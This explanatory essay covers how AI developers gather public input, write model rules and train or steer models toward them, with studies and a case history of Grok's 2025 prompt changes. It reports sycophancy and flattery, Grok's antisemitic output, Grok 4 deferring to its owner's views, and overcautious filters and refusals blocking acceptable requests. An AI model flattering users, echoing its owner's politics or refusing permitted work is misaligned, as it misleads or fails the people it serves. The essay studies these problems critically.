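The 2023 trial gave participants more power to raise their own concerns. A participant could propose a rule that no one at Anthropic had thought of, and others could vote for it. In OpenAI's survey, people could object to the responses they were shown but could not add a new subject. A participant who cared most about how chatbots treat disabled people might never have seen a prompt about it.

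OpenAI's survey fed more directly into the rules of a working product. OpenAI also explained clearly why it refused two proposals, so outsiders can dispute its reasons. But the company could reject any proposal, and participants could not appeal. Those whose proposals were rejected would have better reason to accept the result if OpenAI had said beforehand which kinds of proposal it was willing to adopt.

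Both organisers released their data, so outsiders can check some of the decisions. For example, a researcher could rerun the 2023 selection with a different cut-off and see which rules change. This makes the trials easier to criticise than an ordinary revision by company staff, but it does not give the public control over the outcome.

### How the companies revise their rules now

Neither company appears to have repeated its exercise in 2026. OpenAI still lists public input as an influence on the Model Spec, but it mentioned no new survey when it described the process in March 2026. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and people from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI gets outside views from feedback forms, published criticism and its earlier work on democratic input. Other changes follow from problems in testing, new safety policies and new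 products.

These channels let people point out a bad rule soon after it appears, without waiting for the next survey. But people choose whether to fill in feedback forms, so those who do are likely to be more interested in AI or more annoyed by it than the average user. The company also has no obligation to count their views or explain why it rejected them.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanatory document. Askell and Carlsmith are its lead authors, and other contributors include Anthropic colleagues and several Claude models. Outside experts in fields including law, psychology and philosophy also gave feedback, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Expert advice can improve a rule, but it isn't evidence that the people affected accept the rule.

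The new format also makes a vote like the one in 2023 harder to use. The earlier rules were separate sentences, so the researchers could swap one list for another. Anthropic now prefers to explain its reasons, and Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that models should apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Participants could still vote on particular defaults, such as reticence about abortion, but someone would then have to rewrite the surrounding explanation to fit the vote. This gives the writer more discretion than inserting "Choose the response that" did.

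Anthropic says that publishing Claude's constitution helps people give useful feedback. Yuval Shany argues that the company should have written a more accessible version if it thought the original unsuitable for the public (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Accessibility matters for legitimacy because people cannot easily contest a rule they struggle to find or understand.

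Anthropic also collected opinions on a much larger scale by inviting users to describe how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. Nearly 81,000 took part. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) reports that they came from 159 countries and that many wanted more time for life outside work. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* states that the company uses research by the team of that name to change Claude's behaviour. The study could reveal needs that staff had overlooked, but participants described their lives and wishes rather than choosing between rules, and people who avoid Claude were not included.

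### Why written rules leave room for interpretation

Even if the public approved every word of a document, somebody would still have to apply it to cases its writers had not foreseen. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how much this matters. The team included Anthropic researchers but tested OpenAI's Model Spec because it was the only detailed spec publicly available at the time.

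The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one, a user wanted a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would halve computing costs. They also created versions in which the user strongly favored one of the values. After they removed near-duplicates, about 300,000 requests remained.

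Twelve models from four companies responded to them. For each request, another model scored every response from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. The researchers then calculated:

disagreement = the larger of SD₁ and SD₂

Here SD₁ is the standard deviation of the twelve scores on the first value, and SD₂ is the same for the second. A result of 1.5 or more means at least two models differ by three points or more, enough to separate strong support from neutrality. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

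Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things. The five OpenAI models in the study offer a better test, since the company trains them all toward the same Spec. Three models judged whether the responses complied with it, and the majority verdict counted. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five models tested. All five failed to comply on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

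Clear rules should usually allow at least one of five very different responses, so if none is acceptable, the rules may conflict with each other. For instance, some requests were for information that could help either a researcher or someone planning harm. Answering them conflicted with the safety rules, but refusing conflicted with the rule to assume good intentions.

The judges often disagreed about what the Spec meant. Any two judges reached the same verdict between 68% and 77% of the time. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's survey relied on a single model's reading of the Spec, so its 80% figure might have been different with another model.

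In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. One judge accepted the result because everything in it was true, while another rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. Both readings are defensible, and the accuracy rule did not settle whether it covered omissions. Image generators raise the same problem. One picture of a male surgeon is not false, but a thousand pictures of surgeons with no women among them give a false impression of the profession.

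The researchers wrote the requests to cause conflict, so these results do not show how often ordinary users run into ambiguous rules. Some verdicts may also reflect a judge's mistake instead of a flaw in the Spec, although the researchers checked the disagreements and traced most of them to different interpretations. Newer models may follow the Spec better. In March 2026, OpenAI reported broad improvement over time in its own compliance tests.

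However, clearer models cannot remove the choice between two reasonable readings. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or leave gaps, the outcome depends on the people who rate outputs and on the training algorithms. Whoever applies a norm therefore has part of the power to set it.

OpenAI compares the problem to the relation between a constitution and case law, in which courts settle what general rules mean in particular disputes. The company adds worked examples to the Spec and tries to state how to resolve conflicts between rules. It wants the rules to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", a standard that many of the principles Americans approved in 2023 would not meet.

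The public could also help interpret the rules. Huang and colleagues suggest having participants judge a model's behaviour in particular cases. A developer could pick the cases on which its judges disagree, give a citizens' panel the arguments for each reading, and publish the panel's decisions as examples in the rules. The home-school curriculum case would be a good first choice, since the panel would have to decide whether a truthful answer can leave out something important at the user's request.

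## Training the norm into the model

Suppose a citizens' panel has agreed that a text generator should present the main positions fairly when a user asks about a contested local policy, such as "Should our city expand car-free streets?" To make a model follow this rule, the developer can filter the original training data, fine-tune the model on curated example answers, optimise it against preference data, or have another model judge its answers by the written rule.

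Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so the best evidence on quantities comes from open models such as the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. The figures in this table are for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat version and come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). They cover all subjects, not just politics.

| Method | What the car-free streets rule needs | Scale in Olmo 3 | Who makes the hidden choices |
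|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A test for which documents to remove | About 6 trillion tokens to search | Whoever defines an unsuitable document |
| Curated examples | Questions about local policies with balanced answers | About 2.2 million examples | Whoever writes the answers, often another model |
| Preference data | Pairs of answers and a record of which one won | About 260,000 pairs | Whoever writes the pairs, picks the raters and cleans the data |
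| Written rules | The rule, a list of questions and a judge model | No fixed amount, since software does the judging | Whoever picks the judge and words its instructions |

### Filtering the original data

To filter training data, a developer decides which documents to exclude, runs a classifier over the data, removes the documents it flags and trains the model on the rest. To follow the panel's rule, the developer might remove abusive posts about cyclists or balance the numbers of left-wing and right-wing documents.

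In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify documents from the training data of three open models. In the sample from Olmo 3's original data, 3.84% of documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right, so balancing the two by removing left-leaning documents would shrink the collection by less than 2%. But on news articles that people had already labelled, the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning ones and only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Removing every document it identified as partisan would therefore tilt the remaining data further left.

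Even a perfect filter would suit this rule badly, because a model needs shopkeepers' objections to car-free streets in its training data to describe their case. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that filtering works just as well for a government that wants to suppress its critics' arguments. Users also can't easily tell when a view is missing from what the model learned.

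Adding documents to the training data may work better than removing them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested both with text about AI and found that filtering brought only marginal gains once the data included synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. By analogy, a developer could add even-handed local reporting, though the study did not test political balance.

### Fine-tuning on curated answers

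Here the developer's authors write questions together with the answers they would like to see. One answer might give the positions of residents, traders, disabled drivers and bus companies, along with what traffic counts show. Training then makes each word of that answer more probable:

maximise Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the word at position t in the example answer, and π is the probability that the model gives that word after the question and the preceding words. The model learns to imitate the examples, and the training data doesn't need to include the rule.

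Fine-tuning examples can give a model opinions that nobody intended. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two public datasets for general instruction-following. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and a language model wrote most of Alpaca. Among the examples on contested topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's supported the position in question. The researchers asked the fine-tuned models 550 questions about values. On immigration, training on WildChat raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its share of neutral answers by one point and its share of supportive answers by 15.

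Fine-tuning data is at least small enough to inspect. Ceron's team sampled the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data and found that about 2.6% of examples leaned left or right, which would be about 58,000 in the full set. Left-leaning examples outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to one, an imbalance a developer could correct by hand.

A community can also write its own examples. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) built fine-tuning and preference data from Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions, and had experts compare answers to new questions without knowing which model wrote each answer. The authors' views still shape such a model, but the authors state them openly.

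### Optimising against preference data

Once a reward model has learned from people's choices, the developer trains the generator to maximise:

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this objective, x is the question, y is an answer that the generator produces and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for it. π is the generator in training, and π₀ is a fixed copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have moved apart:

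KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The penalty is zero when the generator and the copy give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the generator gives more probability to answers that the copy would rarely have given. The weight λ, which most papers write as β, sets how strongly the penalty discourages the generator from moving away from the copy. Without this penalty, the generator could drift into strange text that happens to score well.

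The penalty does little to protect minority preferences. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that this objective heavily over-represents the majority, and puts the usual weight between 0.01 and 0.1. Take two answers that the starting model gives equally often, one of which a share p of raters prefers. At the optimum, the odds of the generator giving that answer are:

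odds = (p / (1 − p))^(1/λ)

If 60% of raters prefer a recommendation on car-free streets to a balanced answer, a weight of 1 reproduces their 60–40 split. A weight of 0.1 produces the recommendation 98% of the time, and a weight of 0.01 does so even if only 51% of raters prefer it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains the generator on the pairs without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

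In practice, training often stops well short of that optimum. Bhatia and colleagues found that two standard preference datasets hardly changed their models' stances, because the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style. They call the changes minimal, but the changes matter for a rule about balance. With one of the datasets, the share of neutral answers fell by between 5 and 24 percentage points on all three topics under all three training methods.

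The researchers then made pairs of answers that clearly took opposite sides, for 9,453 prompts. DPO strengthened a stance the model already leaned toward, but moved the model only partway to the opposite stance. Training with a reward model and the penalty moved support for immigration by at most two points. A developer teaching the panel's rule therefore needs to pair balanced answers with one-sided ones, and may have to lower λ.

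Preference data doesn't record why people chose as they did. A rater may prefer the balanced answer because it is fair or because it is shorter. According to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), developers also filter out examples on which raters disagree, which removes the contested questions the panel cared about.

A model can learn habits from its training data that even a careful reader of that data would miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes preference data that looks neutral but passes on the habit of agreeing with the user from the model that wrote the preferred answers. The habit was spread through the whole dataset, and even the examples that researchers selected as most likely to teach it had little more effect than a random selection.

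### Judging answers by written rules

A judge model can score answers against a written rule, and its scores replace r(x, y) in the objective above. The developer needs no human ratings and can apply a new rule as soon as the panel approves it.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives the judge's instructions in full. The judge receives the request, the answer and two reference answers, one left-wing and one right-wing. It rates the answer from 1 (strongly left-wing) to 5 (strongly right-wing), with 3 as balanced. It also scores helpfulness from 0 to 2, so that the model can't earn a good score with vague answers.

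These instructions are public, so anyone can criticise them. They reward answers that reach a genuine conclusion, whereas the panel asked only for a fair account of the positions. What counts as "balanced" also depends on the reference answers. If the right-wing answer is more extreme than the left-wing one, the midpoint moves to the right.

The scale may not fit the question. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) labels questions by their association with the contemporary American left or right, so "racial equity" counts as left-wing wording and "colorblind" as right-wing. Car-free streets may divide a European city by neighbourhood or trade instead of by party. Somebody has to list the actual local positions for the judge model. Different judge models can also interpret the same rule differently, as they did with OpenAI's Model Spec.

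### Less varied answers

Any of these kinds of training can make a model's answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and used software to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. They compared two versions of Olmo 3 that both went through fine-tuning, preference training and a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Final stage | Variety left |
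|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning version | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat version | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The changes are in percentage points of the original model's variety. Preference training considerably reduced the chat version's variety, but fine-tuning reduced variety more in both versions. The reasoning version had learned from the outputs of only two teacher models, while the chat version's examples came from more sources. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes many contested topics, the reasoning version lost 78% of its variety. Its wording stayed varied, so a user might not notice that the content had become uniform.

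Some of this loss is harmless or even useful, since a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. Under the panel's rule, 16 similar answers would be fine if each gave all the main positions, but not if they all left out the disabled drivers. The loss is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out too varied and others too uniform, and that fine-tuning can bring either kind closer to a target level of variety.

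### Agreeing with the user

A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot "Car-free streets will ruin us, won't they?" should get the same facts as a cyclist. Many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, since people like to hear that they are right.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on three open models, including Olmo 3, at each stage of training. This table gives the averages over the three models.

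| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user argues | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion (50% by chance) | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or fails to challenge the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the increase in opinion-matching and flattery came with fine-tuning, so more of the responsibility lies with the developers who chose the examples than with the public's taste for praise. This fits the theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which proves that preference training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. Whether they are depends on the data and the starting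 model, so a developer can check in advance by sampling answers and scoring them.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how hard a user's claim pushes a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They define:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead before the claim − lead after it

A model adopts a suggested answer only if the suggestion pushes it toward that answer by at least as much as its own answer leads its second choice. In 13 versions of open models from five families, the later stages of training increased this lead by a factor of about two to twenty. After these stages, models therefore change their answers less often when a question contains a false claim, even if the claim pushes them just as hard. The larger lead also makes their wrong answers harder to correct.

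In conversation, training had the opposite effect. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the original models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. The original models in Yang's study abandoned their answers far more often, probably because users gave arguments and citations instead of simply objecting. Yao and colleagues also found no single cause. Preference training reduced the tendency to back down in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in OLMo 2.

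### Factual accuracy

Presenting positions fairly is of little use if the facts, such as traffic figures, are wrong. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 22,267 trivia questions before and after fine-tuning and preference training. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points for every model. Wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common, rising from 50 to 1,768 in one Qwen model. Software that flags uncertain answers for a human to check would miss these errors.

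The researchers attribute the increase in confident errors mainly to changes that training made to the models, but their own figures suggest that the chat format matters at least as much. Llama 3 made 18 confident errors before training. After training, it made 637 in the usual chat format but only 108 without it. Across the three models tested this way, the format accounts for between about half and 85% of the increase. People use these models in the chat format, so they still encounter the errors.

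Developers can prevent some of this damage. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered its accuracy on facts outside the examples by 7.4 points from its peak. The loss shrank to 1.7 points when the model's own earlier outputs guided the training, and to 0.9 points when the researchers updated only part of the network. Neither remedy made the model noticeably worse at following instructions, which the training was meant to teach.

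### Political slant in reward models

A reward model can favour some people's opinions even if its developers never chose a side. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and compared the distribution of opinions implied by their scores with the answers of 60 groups. The models consistently matched some groups better than others. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and matched people with more extreme political views less closely. Instructing the models to favour a particular group did not correct these differences.

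Most audits find a different slant in the generators themselves. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that the instruction-tuned versions of three open model families were to the left of their original versions. That shift more likely comes from the fine-tuning examples than from reward models. Across eight policy issues, Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in the training data and those of the models, although a correlation can't prove that the data caused the models' stances.

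A reward model also inherits values from the language model it is built on. When asked for a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is, reward models based on Google's Gemma favoured "Love" and those based on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds on identical preference data. Narrowing the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even then models based on Qwen still differed from the other two. The results concern words about achievement and relationships, not the political left and right. Even so, a developer who collects 5,000 careful comparisons from a citizens' panel may end up with a reward model that partly reflects Meta's or Google's original data.

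### Which method suits an agreed norm

Curated examples are the best place to start for a rule like the panel's. Fine-tuning has a large effect on a model's stances, the examples cost less than mass ratings, and panel members can read them before training begins. The main danger is that the examples will reflect their writers' own views. The developer can reduce this risk by having people on each side of the street dispute approve the passage that states their position, which also gives both sides a reason to accept the result.

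Outsiders can criticise the written rule more easily than thousands of examples, and the developer can use it to extend the training to many more questions. But the panel approved only the rule itself, and has not approved how the judge interprets it. The developer should publish the judge's instructions with a sample of its verdicts, and let the panel overrule any of those verdicts.

Training on preference data gives far more people a say, which is good for pluralism, but the training objective then turns a modest majority preference into near-uniform behaviour. It is better suited to questions of clarity and tone, where being outvoted does people little harm. Filtering training data is best reserved for material that injures someone, such as sexual images of children, where the developer wants the model to be unable to produce it.

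### Norms in unfamiliar situations

No training set can cover every local dispute, so a model has to apply the rule to disputes it wasn't trained on. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested this kind of generalization with a charter of seven clauses. The models trained first on text covering all seven clauses, then on fine-tuning examples for only five. They followed those five almost perfectly. On the other two, the earlier text raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53% and a Gemma model's from 26% to 37%, so it helped, but much less than fine-tuning examples did.

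A model's political balance can depend as much on the user as on the subject. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer releases have since replaced. All six leaned left by default and moved right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and those that leaned furthest left moved the most. An auditor who asks about car-free streets without giving any background could therefore get balanced answers when the shopkeeper and the cyclist do not.

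Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts in which values conflicted, affected groups disagreed or essential information was missing. Across four models, only 13.7% of responses handled the difficulty well, and 27.2% did so at least partly. The prompts were deliberately hard, so results on everyday prompts should be better. But many of the failures looked like cautious, sensible answers. In some, the model merged conflicting positions into one, and in others it picked an interpretation when it should have asked the user for the missing detail.

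## Instructions, filters and questions back to the user

A developer can also steer a generator without retraining it. Suppose a resident asks a city's chatbot, "Should our city expand car-free streets?" A filter may first block the question if it looks forbidden. Software then places the system prompt before the question. The operator can include the panel's rule about presenting the main positions fairly in that prompt. The software may also search approved sources and add the passages it finds. The model processes all of this as one text and produces an answer, a refusal or a question back to the resident. A second filter may check that output before the resident sees it.

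None of these steps changes the trained model. They cost little, take effect quickly and are as quick to undo. For the same reasons, a few employees can replace an agreed norm overnight, and users who see only the answers may never find out.

### System prompts and who can override them

The operator's instructions may conflict with the user's or the developer's. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, and the model should follow the higher-ranking one. The model should also be objective by default, and users and operators can override this only with an explicit instruction. A campaign group could therefore use OpenAI's model to build a chatbot that argues for car-free streets. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Outsiders would need to see those messages to check whether it keeps the promise.

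### Grok in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which replies to users publicly on his social network, X. Between February and July 2025, Grok's political answers changed several times after edits to its instructions.

In February, according to PolitiFact, X users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok's answers about people who spread misinformation so that it wouldn't name Musk. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt on 14 May that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

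xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that anyone could comment on each change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists two further promises. The company would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. A review process already existed, but whoever made the change had got around it.

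Later changes to Grok followed Musk's complaints. In June, he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. In early July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* reports that, with those instructions, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok also told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

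When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", which WUSF (2025) notes is in line with Musk's views. The default changed after his complaint without any panel, survey or published rule.

The worst failure began late on 7 July, when an update accidentally restored some of Grok's old instructions. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update*. xAI apologised, removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

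The company also tested the instructions to find which ones had caused the trouble. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the three lines it identified. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. In a hateful thread, the instruction about tone led Grok to add to the hate. An employee who checked the prompt only for political content could easily have approved that line, so developers need to test new instructions on the model as well as read them.

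The prompt history that xAI published was incomplete. Willison points out that it does not contain the line about offending people. He recommends that the public copy update automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt.

xAI made a further change that month, after finding that the newer Grok 4 answered "What do you think?" by searching for what Musk or the company had said. It added the line "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". Nobody had told the model to agree with its owner, according to xAI's explanation. The model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own and should align itself with the company.

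To measure the effect of the successive prompts, *The New York Times* applied them to Grok and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved left (FlowingData, 2025), mostly on social issues such as abortion. Instructions can evidently move a model's politics a long way without moving every answer in the intended direction.

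A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave more neutral answers to the same questions. This suggests that most of the slant came from the instructions rather than from training. It also explains why xAI could reverse its changes so quickly. A developer that has promised to follow a citizens' panel could correct mistakes just as quickly, provided it announces each change and publishes the answers to a fixed set of questions before and after.

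### Approved sources

Looking up sources before answering helps most with factual questions. For the question about car-free streets, the operator might approve the city's traffic counts, air-quality measurements and published studies of shop takings as sources. The model then bases its answer on passages from these sources and can link to them.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, with and without Wikipedia passages. On average, the passages raised accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The weaker models gained 15 to 30 percentage points, while the strongest gained 2 to 8.

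Good sources don't make up for details missing from a request. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* gave AI research assistants deliberately incomplete requests and found that the citations supported the answers about as well as they did for complete requests, but the answers covered less of what the user needed. For example, a resident who forgets to name their city might get accurate, well-referenced findings about a different one.

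Users also do little to check what they read. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each saw one answer that contradicted its source, and only one identified the error. The operator therefore has to check the links itself.

Choosing the list of sources also involves values. Traffic counts don't show how much a disabled driver minds losing a parking space, so the list needs testimony from affected people on both sides. xAI's instruction to distrust the media was also a policy on sources, although the company presented it as a defence against bias. The panel that sets the rule should therefore be able to see the list and propose additions.

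### Filters and the requests they wrongly block

A filter usually scores each request or output by how likely it is to break the norm, and blocks anything above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable requests.

When violations are rare, as they often are, even a good filter blocks mostly acceptable requests. Suppose 1,000 of every 1,000,000 requests break the norm, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block 950 violations and 9,990 acceptable requests.

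| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the norm | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 | 989,060 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 blocks are correct:

share of correct blocks = 950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

The filter wrongly blocks more than ten acceptable requests for every violation it stops. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block no more than about 0.1% of acceptable requests.

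A second check can help. If a slower model reviewed everything the filter blocks, and correctly judged 95% of both the acceptable requests and the violations, it would release all but about 500 of the acceptable requests and still stop about 900 violations. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same words, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors.

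Whether ten mistakes per violation is acceptable depends on what the filter prevents. That rate may be reasonable for stopping sexual images of real people who have not consented, since a user who loses a harmless picture can try again. It would be very hard to justify for enforcing a rule about political balance, where the developer could train the model to answer better instead.

The average error rate also doesn't show whose requests are wrongly blocked. Suppose 5% of the acceptable requests come from people who write about abuse for good reasons, such as survivors, nurses and historians. If the filter wrongly blocks 10% of their requests, they account for 4,995 of the 9,990 mistakes. The error rate for everyone else is about 0.5%, and the developer can truthfully report an average of 1%. Filters that react to particular words are likely to make this kind of mistake, because victims of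 abuse and the people who study it use many of the same words as abusers. Developers should therefore publish error rates by topic, language and dialect, and give users a way to appeal.

Filtering can also protect the powerful. According to The Star (2025), Grok received instructions in February 2025 to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. This put the speech of journalists and critics at risk. Because the norm itself was wrong, a more accurate filter would only have suppressed their speech more thoroughly.

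### Refusals

In a refusal, the model itself declines a request, usually because of its training or system prompt. This can keep a chatbot from influencing an election, but it doesn't remove the model's leaning. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, tested this by asking two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races and telling them not to hedge.

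The consumer apps refused to make a recommendation, but through the interfaces that businesses use to build their own products, Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. Parikh later got the consumer apps to answer with simple prompts, and their recommendations largely matched those from the business interfaces. OpenAI objects that the test required a recommendation and does not reflect how people use ChatGPT. The objection is fair for ordinary users, but a model with such a leaning may also favour one side in which issues it mentions.

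### Asking the user what they meant

Asking the user a question works well when values are contested, because it leaves the choice to them. A chatbot could ask, "Would you like the arguments on both sides or a recommendation?"

Models have often failed to ask for clarification even when they could recognise that a question was ambiguous. When Su and Cardie asked models whether a question was ambiguous, most identified the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. When given those questions to answer, no model asked for clarification in more than about 5% of cases. Adding Wikipedia passages made them ask even less, possibly because the passages made the question look answerable. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers.

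Newer assistants ask questions more often, but they need to ask about the right missing details. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found that leaving out the place, period or exact technical term usually harmed an answer more than leaving out the user's preferences about it. A chatbot that can ask the resident only one question should therefore ask which city they mean rather than how long the answer should be.

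People generally welcome questions if they notice them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google study of people who had real questions about their own health. In the first round of interviews, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for several turns before it answered. In the second, the assistant placed its questions within long answers, and only one in ten participants answered any of them directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical.

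The researchers then put the questions in one column and the answer so far in another. In a trial with 130 people, participants found this version more helpful and better tailored to them than an ordinary chatbot, but they had no clear preference about which to use next time. The trial changed both the layout and the model's behaviour, so it can't show how much the questions themselves contributed.

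Zheng and colleagues found a less welcome effect in a study of 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
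| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The gap between how often people accepted correct answers and how often they accepted faulty ones barely changed, from 22 to 24 percentage points. So the questions seem to have made people more accepting in general, but not much better or worse at telling good answers from bad. Among those who answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty answer when the fault was about something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was about something else. For example, someone who said they would fit the lock themselves might overlook that it would arrive a week too late.

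Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that a topic is settled once they have discussed it, or an answer that follows their stated preference may look more carefully prepared. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Either way, the software should check its answer most carefully on the points it asked about. A resident who has just chosen "both sides" may be especially likely to trust that the chatbot has given both.

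### Refusing every underspecified request

To avoid imposing a norm, a generator can refuse a request until it is specific, an option that Peinl and colleagues listed. This would make most generators close to useless, though it looks neutral because the generator never has to choose for the user. Of the 1,000 questions that Su and Cardie sampled, 575 were ambiguous, so a generator that applied the rule perfectly would refuse more than half.

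A real version would also refuse many clear questions, because most of the models in that study classified clear questions as ambiguous. If a model correctly classified 70% of the ambiguous questions but misclassified half of the clear ones, it would refuse about 615 of the 1,000, and about a third of those refusals would be mistakes.

People don't expect precise wording from one another. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that they rarely ask about ambiguous wording, which speakers often use to be brief when more detail wouldn't help with the task. A rule that punished brevity would burden everyone, especially people who write in a second language or don't know the technical terms.

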